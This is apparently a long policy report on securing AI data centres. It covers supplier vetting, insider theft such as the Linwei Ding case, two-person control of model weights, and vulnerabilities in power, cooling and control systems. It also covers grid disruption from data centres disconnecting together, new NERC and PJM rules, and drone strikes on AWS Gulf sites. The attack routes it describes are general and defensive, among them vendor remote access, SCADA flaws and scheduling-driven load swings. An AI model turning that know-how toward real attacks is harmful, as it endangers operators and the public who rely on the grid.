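WilmerHale advises developers to find out where each supplier designs, makes, programs, updates and services its equipment, and who ultimately owns the supplier. The advice covers power, cooling, control, security and network systems. The country on the label may be a poor guide to the risk, since a controller assembled in Ohio could receive its updates from Shenzhen. WilmerHale also recommends listing every system that could communicate with the outside, along with the channels it could use and whom it could contact.

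An operator can also ask for a *bill of materials*, a list of the parts or software in a product. The FCC has proposed requiring these lists, but a large buyer can already demand them in its contracts. They help an operator find every affected machine when someone discovers a flaw. They are less useful against deliberate tampering, because someone who secretly adds a chip won't list it.

Before installation, engineers can monitor a device on an isolated network for unexpected traffic, check it for undeclared radios, compare its firmware with a signed copy from the manufacturer and X-ray a sample of circuit boards. These tests may find crude changes, but they could all miss a function triggered by a particular date or signal.

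The design of the site can reduce the damage from whatever the tests miss. Equipment that doesn't need an outside connection shouldn't have one. Buying from two manufacturers also helps if each brand serves its own half of the site. If one brand shuts down, a training run can restart on the other half at a lower speed. If an operator instead mixes two brands of transceiver throughout the network, a shutdown of either could stop the run, because the accelerators have to work together. Using two brands also means the operator has to test and update two product lines and keep spares for both.

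### People with legitimate access

An AI developer's researchers know its methods and may also be able to read training code or checkpoints. The data centre operator's technicians may know little about the models, but they can remove disks, replace servers and connect to the management network.

Contractors' access is easy to underestimate. Guards and cleaners enter when few other people are around, and engineers may connect remotely to the chillers or generators they maintain. The American Security Project says that insiders at water and energy suppliers could also halt a data centre.

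Construction workers arrive before the operator has installed most of its security. A large campus can have thousands of them, many employed for a few weeks by a subcontractor. They learn the layout and can reach cable routes and spaces that are later walled in. Where a landlord builds the site, the AI developer may not know who the workers are. Vetting every worker would be slow, so an operator may do better to supervise work in the most sensitive rooms and photograph cable routes before closing them up.

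### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the indictment, he copied material from Google's source files into the Notes app on a company laptop, converted it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He began in May 2022 and continued for about a year, while taking a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founding another. Later, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there when he was in China.

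Google questioned Ding in December 2023 about a later set of uploads, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google searched his older activity and found the earlier uploads only after learning he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. The stolen files described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. They ran to thousands of pages, but that was far too little data for a limit on outgoing data to have stopped him. Google had the records needed to reconstruct the theft but did not search them until more than a year after it began.

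### Survey figures on insiders

The American Security Project reports that insider breaches are five times more frequent than breaches by outsiders, citing IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches. IBM's findings don't seem to support this. Among the 600 breached organisations it studied, which came from many industries, phishing was the most common way in. Malicious insiders caused the most expensive breaches, at an average of $4.92 million.

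Estimates of how often insiders cause security incidents depend on whether mistakes are counted. Insiders played a part in 35 per cent of the more than 10,000 breaches in Verizon's 2024 study, but 73 per cent of those cases were errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. An insider may have acted deliberately in the rest, which make up about 9 per cent of all breaches. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 study of insider incidents attributed 55 per cent to negligence and 25 per cent to malice. It covered only organisations that had already had an incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are, and its sponsor, DTEX, sells software for detecting insiders.

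According to the American Security Project, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid gave insiders the highest scores in a January 2026 assessment, 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact. These scores are judgements rather than counts of incidents, and they apply to the grid. There seem to be no reliable figures for AI data centres, and any survey would miss thefts that the victims never noticed.

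### Vetting, shared control and logging

Employers vet people by confirming their identity and checking their work history, criminal record and sometimes their finances. These checks can fail even when done properly. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker who passed its background check with a stolen US identity. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in US history, held high-level security clearances. People also change after joining, so checks need repeating, which costs money and can make staff feel distrusted.

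Operators should also remove access before they dismiss anyone. Prosecutors charged the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, alleging that Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information in February 2025 after a federal contractor fired them. Both already had convictions for computer crimes.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from doing something dangerous alone, such as copying a model's weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights. Approval is safer when software picks the second person at random than when the first person chooses. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a thief. If software picks, the thief has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a willing partner. If the thief can choose among 200 colleagues, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent, although asking around risks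 exposure.

The extra work is manageable if the rule covers few actions. A hundred requests a day, each taking the second person ten minutes, would require nearly 17 hours of work, or about two full-time jobs. Delays in an emergency cost more. A 20-minute wait for approval would cost $100,000 for the training run in the earlier example. Operators can let one person act in an emergency and have someone else review the action immediately afterwards, but they must then watch for people who invent emergencies.

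*Separation of duties* divides a task between jobs so that, for example, the engineer who changes the training code can't also approve the change, and the administrator of a server can't delete its logs. This requires more staff, and fewer people can fix a problem from start to finish. Logging interferes less with daily work, but someone has to read the logs. Strict alerts produce many false alarms, and broad monitoring collects a lot of information about innocent employees.

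The most disputed question is whether to vet people by nationality. Supporters argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, which can also put pressure on their relatives in China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* for extreme vetting and security clearances at leading AI developers. Since the US government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, a clearance requirement would exclude most foreign researchers without naming any country.

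That would exclude a large part of the workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, while 37 per cent had American degrees. Some of those with Chinese degrees are now US citizens, but a hostile atmosphere could drive them away too. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States after a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage, and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group helped to run the survey, which may have made worried scientists more likely to respond, and the survey concerned prosecutions at universities more than vetting by companies. The objection is still serious, because researchers who leave may take their knowledge to a rival. US employment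 law also generally forbids private employers from rejecting people because of their national origin.

Vetting people according to their access avoids much of this problem. If 50 of a developer's 5,000 employees can reach the model weights, the developer can check those 50 thoroughly, whatever their nationality, and require two of them to approve each copy. This works less well for protecting research methods, because hundreds of researchers need to know them to do their jobs.

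## Power, cooling and the electricity grid

Accidental or deliberate faults in an AI data centre's power and cooling equipment can shut down the site and damage hardware that takes months to replace. The largest campuses draw so much electricity that they can also disturb the grid that supplies them.

### How power and cooling reach a chip

Electricity may arrive at a campus at 230,000 volts, while the core of an accelerator needs about one volt. Transformers lower the voltage in stages, first for distribution around the campus and then for each building. Inside the building, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over at once if the incoming power drops or fails. Power units in the rack convert the current to direct current, and small regulators beside the chip lower the voltage for the last time.

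The batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load only through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The review is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Some sites have UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) that each serve many racks, and others put units of a few kilowatts inside the racks. A different design stores energy in a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over.

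Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run much of the equipment that carries heat from the chips to the chillers outside. These small industrial computers read sensors and operate valves and motors. Staff supervise the PLCs through central software, often called SCADA. Protective relays monitor the electrical circuits and open a breaker when a reading is abnormal. Other operational technology (OT) systems control fire suppression and door locks.

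How quickly a site overheats depends on which part of the cooling stops. The examples below assume that the chips keep running at full power and that all their heat stays in the material listed.

| What stops | What absorbs the heat | Time to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow over one 1 kW accelerator | 1 kg of copper | 8 seconds |
| Heat removal from one 100 kW rack | 100 litres of coolant | 84 seconds |
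| Chillers at a 100 MW site, with pumps still running | 1 million litres of water | 14 minutes |

The pumps therefore need protection more urgently than the chillers. Many operators put pumps on battery power but leave the chillers without power until the generators start, and a large chiller can then take several minutes to restart. A tank of cold water provides cooling in the meantime, provided its valves open.

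In October 2023, a contractor upgrading the cooling system at an Equinix data centre in Singapore mistakenly sent a signal that closed the valves on the system's tanks. The temperature rose, and DBS and Citibank lost services for hours. About 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed. Both banks had backup sites, but technical problems delayed the switch. An intruder with access to the same controls could have sent the same signal deliberately.

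### Damage to hardware

Overheating alone seldom destroys accelerators, because they slow down and then switch off when they get too hot. Other faults are more dangerous. Coolant can leak onto live electronics, and water from the air condenses on them if the coolant is too cold. A voltage surge can damage many power units at once.

Researchers have shown that commands alone can destroy electrical equipment. In a 2007 test for the US government, Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by interfering with its controls. In 2022 the security company Armis found flaws in APC's Smart-UPS units, which are common in offices and server rooms, and exploited them to burn out a unit over a network. Neither test involved equipment from a modern AI campus, and well-designed equipment has cut-outs that work without software. But an operator who relies on software alone to keep equipment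 within safe limits has no protection once an intruder controls that software.

The time needed to replace equipment can matter more than its price. An operator can restart an overheated server the same day, while a new transformer can take more than two years to arrive.

### The Daejeon fire

The fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 shows how a fault in supporting equipment can spread. Workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries from a fifth-floor computer room to the basement, partly to reduce the risk of fire, when one ignited. Police later concluded that the workers had not properly disconnected the power. The fire involved 384 batteries and took about 22 hours to put out, partly because firefighters were reluctant to spray large amounts of water near the servers.

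The fire destroyed 96 government systems. The cooling had also failed, so officials shut down the other 551 to prevent overheating. Postal banking, identity checks and many other public services stopped across the country. Officials later raised the total from 647 systems to 709, because the software that held the full inventory had been offline during the first count.

About a fifth of the systems were working again after the first week, and full recovery took about three months. The government had other data centres, but most of the systems had no duplicate ready to take over. Some data was permanently lost. The government had not copied an online drive for civil servants elsewhere because of its size, 858 terabytes.

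The Daejeon site was not an AI data centre, and an AI developer could rent computing elsewhere more easily than a government can rebuild hundreds of different systems. But AI data centres share the physical risk, since many also keep lithium-ion batteries near or inside their racks. It is also tempting to keep checkpoints at only one site, as with the civil servants' drive, because they are large and expensive to copy.

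### How attackers could reach the controls

Manufacturers of chillers, generators and UPS units often keep a remote connection to the equipment they sell, to diagnose faults and install updates. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's login details gets the same access. An attacker can also use such a connection to get from the plant equipment to the data. In 2013 thieves used credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the US retailer Target, then stole 40 million payment card numbers.

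OT should be on a separate network from office computers, but the separation is often poor. Engineers want to see temperature readings at their desks, and each connection added for such purposes gives an intruder another route into the OT network. Even doubt about the separation can lead a company to halt operations. When ransomware infected Colonial Pipeline's office systems in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution, although the malware had not reached the pipeline's controls.

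The management software can also have security flaws. In 2023 the security company Trellix found nine vulnerabilities in a data-centre management program from CyberPower and a power distribution unit from Dataprobe. An attacker could have used these vulnerabilities to cut power to servers. Both manufacturers released fixes. The American Security Project reports that CISA's red teams have repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in OT, and that SCADA software with known flaws remains in wide use.

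Operators can make these routes much harder to use. They can keep a supplier's connection switched off until an engineer approves each visit, and use one-way links that send readings out but let no commands in. Mechanical limits on temperature and pressure still work after an intruder has changed the software. Staff also need to practise running the plant by hand, and to keep offline copies of the controllers' programs so they can restore them.

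An operator has much less control over utilities outside its site. According to the American Security Project, most water systems that serve large clusters of data centres are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff and outdated control software. It says a large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. CISA has programmes for both water and information technology, but the American Security Project says no federal body covers the connection between them.

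The danger of losing the water supply depends on the type of cooling. Sites that recirculate their water and release heat through dry coolers need little from the utility once the system is full. A 100 MW site that relied entirely on evaporation would use at least 3,600 cubic metres a day, so even a tank the size of an Olympic swimming pool would last less than 17 hours. The operator of such a site would have some time to respond to an attack on the water utility, but would depend on batteries immediately if grid power failed.

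### Volt Typhoon and Aliquippa

Volt Typhoon is the name Microsoft gave in 2023 to a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024 CISA and other agencies said the group had been inside some US communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. Many of the victims had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. The hackers mostly used stolen accounts and administration tools already on the machines, which left little malware to find.

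One victim was the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, a small utility in Massachusetts. The hackers stayed in its network for about ten months and took information about its operating procedures and grid layout that would help in planning an attack. They aren't known to have disrupted service there or at any other US utility.

The American Security Project, citing the FBI, puts the number of compromised organisations at about 200. Its list includes thirteen gas pipeline operators, but the thirteen appears to come from a separate Chinese campaign between 2011 and 2013. Counts of victims are less dependable than the evidence for long-term access, which is strong.

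The attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 was much cruder. A group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a PLC made by the Israeli company Unitronics at a station that regulates water pressure, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Staff switched to manual operation, and neither the supply nor the quality of drinking water suffered. US agencies later said the group had compromised at least 75 such devices, including 34 at US water facilities. Many were reachable from the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password.

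The Aliquippa attack shows that attackers with little skill can reach a utility's controls, and that a utility can keep working if its staff know how to run it manually. Manual operation might be harder at a data centre, where engineers have only minutes or seconds to correct a cooling fault.

In April 2026 NERC confirmed that it was watching the grid for renewed Iran-linked attacks on PLCs, according to the American Security Project.

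### When data centres leave the grid

Data centres have already disturbed the grid by accident. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Equipment on the line automatically disconnected it and then tried to reconnect it, as it would after a brief fault such as a branch touching a wire. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, and each time the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for at most 66 milliseconds.

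Demand fell by about 1,500 MW even though the grid's protection worked correctly every time. NERC found that all of the lost demand came from data centres and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. The data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power.

Most of the lost load disconnected because of a setting that counts voltage disturbances. It typically moves a site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours. Sites with flywheel systems also tend to need manual reconnection, while sites with ordinary battery systems return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.

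Grid operators must balance generation and demand second by second. When demand suddenly falls, the generators briefly produce too much, which makes them spin faster and raises the frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for losing this much demand at once. NERC (2026) acknowledged that the planning studies in use had not predicted these losses.

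The effects in July 2024 were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage reached 107 per cent of normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment used to support it when demand is high.

The same thing happened on a larger scale at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., reports that 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell nearly 4 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM told power stations to reduce their output and regained balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes allowed.

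The second wave is more worrying because it shows that one group of data centres can set off another. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon, blames copied designs. Each building's controls worked as intended and kept the servers running, so the operators recorded a success. But companies have reused similar designs and settings across campuses, so thousands of devices react to the same dip at the same moment. Nobody coordinated those settings with how the grid reconnects a faulty line.

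PJM coped each time, and it is part of the Eastern Interconnection, one of the largest grids in the world. Texas has a smaller, separate grid. Its operator, ERCOT, calculated in 2025 that the grid could safely lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once, well below the loss in Virginia.

The risk will probably grow with the industry. PJM (2026) reports that it serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030. The July loss equalled more than a third of the current total. If the total reached 40,000 MW, a third would be over 13,000 MW, although one fault is unlikely to affect so many sites unless they cluster as tightly as those in northern Virginia. Reconnection is a further hazard, because demand would exceed supply if thousands of megawatts returned together.

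### Swings from synchronised training

A training campus can also disturb the grid during normal operation. Its accelerators alternate between calculating together, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. If 100,000 accelerators each drop from 1,000 to 400 watts, the site's demand falls by 60 MW, then rises again when the next round of calculation starts. This cycle can repeat every few seconds. Saving a checkpoint or restarting after a crash produces similar jumps. Meta reported instant swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.

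A factory may change its demand by as much, but rarely with such a regular rhythm. Power grids and the shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate. A load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation, just as small, well-timed pushes move a playground swing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that computing loads have caused significant oscillations that developed within seconds and left operators little or no time to respond.

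In 2025, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia proposed several ways to reduce swings in power demand. Software can give waiting chips pointless calculations to keep their demand steady, the chips can limit how fast their own power changes, and batteries can even out the swings. The extra calculations waste electricity, and batteries cost money. Operators also have to secure these systems, since an intruder who switched them off would bring the swings back.

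### Could someone do it deliberately?

All the grid disturbances described above were accidents or side effects of normal work. No public evidence shows that anyone has used an AI data centre to attack a grid. The American Security Project warns that coordinated attackers could manipulate the scheduling of computing jobs to make a single site's demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW, and that this might cause cascading failures.

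A single change of 100 MW seems unlikely to bring down a large grid, because PJM has withstood a loss nearly 38 times as big. It could do more harm on a weak local network. A capable attacker could also time the change for when the grid was already under strain, repeat it at a damaging rhythm or act at several sites at once. Acting at several sites would require control of the scheduling or power systems at each campus, and the campuses may belong to different companies.

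The best-known simulation studies of this kind of attack concern household appliances. In 2018 Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University modelled an attacker who switches on large numbers of internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 per cent increase in demand caused a chain of failures that cut off 86 per cent of the load. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) simulated such attacks on a detailed model of the Texas grid that included the protections real grids have, such as automatic disconnection of some customers. The attacks could still cause local blackouts or split the grid, but blacking out the whole system was much harder.

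The later study is the better guide to how a grid would respond, but data centres change the attacker's task. A 1,000 MW campus draws as much power as a million air conditioners at 1 kilowatt each, so an attacker would need to compromise a few well-defended organisations instead of a million poorly defended homes. Both simulations also predate the tendency of data centres to disconnect from the grid together. An attacker who caused a fault on the right line, perhaps through an armed attack on a substation, might make them all disconnect without controlling any of them. Until operators change the settings behind the Virginia events, this seems more plausible than an attack that manipulates computing jobs.

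### Technical rules for large loads

Regulators have focused on making large computing sites *ride through* disturbances, which means staying connected, or reconnecting promptly, when the voltage or frequency briefly leaves its normal range. A battery UPS can already carry the servers through a 66-millisecond dip. Much of the remedy is therefore to stop sites from running on generators for hours afterwards.

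In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies recommendations, and their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. On 4 May 2026, it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC had previously issued only two others at that level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

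The alert sets out seven actions. Grid companies should, for example, collect each site's UPS settings, test each site's response to a 10 per cent voltage change before it opens, install fault recorders and study what would happen if many sites disconnected at once. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to act. The alert placed no duties on the data centres, which NERC did not yet regulate.

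The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC and the interstate grid, can order binding standards. In June it told PJM it was concerned that PJM's rules lacked ride-through requirements and limits on how fast large loads may change their demand (PJM, 2026). On 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until the end of the year to submit its first standards. FERC also asked for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

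*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the three parts of the August drafts. CLO-001 covers the studies and technical data needed before a site connects. CLO-002 requires sites to share operating data with the grid operator and follow its instructions. CLO-003 covers fault recorders and the process for setting protective equipment. NERC had first proposed to register sites from 20 MW, but the drafts start at 50 MW for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards passed their final industry ballot with that threshold in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC and PJM each submitted their proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

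| Measure | Who has to comply | Does it require ride-through? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC alert of May 2026 | Grid companies | No | Reports were compulsory, the actions were not |
| NERC's first standards | Sites of 50 MW or more, and grid companies | No, NERC expects to add this later | Awaiting FERC's approval |
| PJM's proposed rules | Computing sites of 50 MW or more in its region | Yes | Awaiting FERC's approval, with a proposed start on 16 January 2027 |
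| Texas rules | Large loads in ERCOT's region | Yes | In force since 1 August 2026 |

NERC's first standards would therefore not have prevented the Virginia events, though they would have helped engineers to predict and analyse them. Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, estimates that FERC will approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027, with more technical ones to follow. PJM's proposal would take effect sooner, giving existing sites a year to comply. PJM says the proposal would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had been following it. The Texas utility regulator approved its own ride-through rules that same month (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

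Complying will be difficult for some older sites. According to Savalia's commentary, some need only new settings, but others need changes to manufacturers' software or a redesign that could take years. Operators have a reason to cooperate with the grid's planners before the rules become binding. If ERCOT's planners doubt a site's settings, they assume that it will disconnect whenever the voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not reconnect. A site that documents better performance can get a more favourable assessment.

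These measures do little against deliberate interference. An intruder could use a supplier's remote connection to change the settings of a site that had met every ride-through requirement when it was inspected. NERC's working group on large loads had planned a separate proposal on security, but in August it referred the work to another group, according to Meier. The power companies that supply the largest campuses must follow cybersecurity standards, but the first NERC standards for data centres don't extend those protections to the OT on the customer's side of the connection.

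## Physical attacks by states, groups and individuals

An attacker with explosives or a rifle can stop a data centre without access to its network. Repairing the damage can take much longer than recovering from a remote attack on the power controls. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 may have been the first on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

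### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud division) data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that firefighters cut the power to the building and its backup generators while they put the fire out.

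AWS did not attribute the problems at its data centres to drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported them, according to The Stack. AWS said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE, and that another had come down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

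About 60 AWS services failed in the region. Customers of three large UAE banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app, lost service, according to Christian (2026) in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The disruption stayed mostly local, whereas earlier AWS software failures had spread around the world, as Chan (2026) pointed out in *Iran’s revenge*.

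Amazon repeatedly underestimated how long recovery would take. It first told customers that reconnecting the burned site would take several hours, and later at least a day. By 2 March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April it estimated that recovery in the UAE would take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

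Drone activity disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again in late March, though the company did not confirm any direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The ministry did not name the company, but a source told the Financial Times that it was Amazon, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026).

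On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its UAE zones. It was still trying to restore its two other UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere and that AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Neither Amazon nor Bahraini or US officials had responded when Euronews (2026) reported the claim. Amazon's Bahrain operation had been offline since April, so a July strike would have interrupted little service, though it could have destroyed equipment that still held data.

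The damage in March is well established, but Iran's intentions are less clear. Iranian media said at the time that the aim was to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy forces. In April, the Guards described an attack on an Amazon site as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July, they cited US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

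These statements show how Iran wanted to justify the attacks, but they don't establish how it chose the targets. The drone that damaged the Bahrain site in March may have been aimed at something else nearby. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, as Fortune reported, but no public evidence shows that it used these sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may have wanted several effects at once or simply been demonstrating what it could do.

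### Why losing two zones defeated the design

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three *availability zones*. A zone is one or more data centres, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone. It kept working normally after the first UAE zone lost power, but errors increased as the second failed, according to the AWS updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* records that the third zone kept running, although some of its services depended on the other two.

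Suppose three equal zones each run at two-thirds of capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the last zone can handle only half the total demand, and some data may become unreadable. To save space, a storage system can split a file into two halves, calculate a third piece from both, and put one piece in each zone. Rebuilding the file then takes any two of the three pieces.

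This design works well when failures are independent. If each zone has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. A war removes that independence, because an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach the others. A 1 per cent annual chance of an attack that hits two zones makes a double failure more than 30 times as likely.

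Amazon keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that they can exchange data quickly. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back, but about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres and back, roughly the distance from the Gulf to western Europe. That delay would slow any system that has to confirm each change at both sites. Emergency copies don't need to be so closely synchronised, so they can be much further away.

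Christian explains that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers are often legally required to keep their data inside the country, so many could not use a foreign copy and had to wait for the local sites to recover. Christian suggests that governments may eventually change these laws to allow foreign backups.

A training campus is more exposed than the Gulf sites in one respect, because a run that depends on all the campus's accelerators has no second zone that can take over. The developer can restart the run elsewhere only if it has a recent checkpoint at another site and can find enough accelerators.

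### When the law of armed conflict allows an attack

The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. This test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but Just Security's legal analysis applies the same test to them as customary law.

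A data centre can be classified as a target only if that particular site serves armed forces or is expected to, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not make all its buildings targets. A site that runs or updates a military AI model could qualify, but not one that only trained the model before the war and has since moved on to other work.

An attacker must decide whether a target is military before striking it and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt. An attack launched to find out what a site does would therefore be unlawful. The Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so it probably did not store sensitive data at the Gulf sites. It is more plausible that armed forces used the sites to run AI close to the fighting, since distance causes delays, but there is no public evidence of that either.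 If no armed force was using the sites or about to use them, the strikes were illegal.

Most lawyers agree that military use can make a whole building a military objective, even if much of it serves civilians. They disagree about whether an attacker must count the loss of the civilian part when deciding whether the harm would be excessive. Suppose a building has 1,000 servers, of which 50 process military intelligence and 950 serve hospitals and banks. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker doesn't have to count the loss of the 950 civilian servers, because no bomb could destroy only the other 50. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker does have to count it. The attacker must also consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

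Both views require an attacker to count foreseeable deaths and injuries, including those of patients who lose critical care because a medical service fails. An attacker need not count inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, under either view. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage to an object, which matters in a case like Bahrain, where some data was lost permanently. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* also raises the questions of whether data can itself be a lawful target and whether data centre staff could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

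SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets. Whether a building is a lawful target currently depends on how it is used, so a general exemption would probably require new law. SMEX also wants governments and operators to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets. Just Security's analysis suggests that armed forces could use their own data centres, as South Korea does, or self-contained units that hold no civilian data. If they have to share, they could avoid sites that also support hospitals or banks. They could also back up military data elsewhere. Destroying one site would then achieve less, so on the ICRC's view the same harm to civilians would be harder to justify.

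### Violence and lawful opposition in peacetime

In peacetime, open violence is more likely to come from individuals and small groups than from states. In 2021 a US court sentenced Seth Pendley to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to take down about 70 per cent of the internet, but destroying one building would not have done that. The FBI arrested him after an undercover agent gave him fake explosives.

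A bomb can interrupt the services a building provides without destroying the building. On Christmas Day 2020, a man blew himself up in a camper van outside an AT&T telecommunications building in Nashville. The building lost its main power. Fire and water kept engineers from running the backup generators, and phone and internet services failed across parts of several states. The FBI found no sign that the bomber wanted to bring about political change.

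Attackers can also target the electricity supply. In 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, at a cost of more than $15 million. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and repaired the substation in about a month. In 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers, some of them for several days. DHS warned that year that domestic extremists had been making credible, specific plans to attack electricity infrastructure since at least 2020. In 2024, the FBI arrested a man it accused of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into a Nashville substation.

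The warning and these cases show which parts of a data centre campus are easiest to attack. Substations and chillers stand outdoors, and someone outside the fence may be able to damage them without going near the servers. Because the warning and most of the cases concern power and telecommunications, they don't show how often people plan to attack AI data centres.

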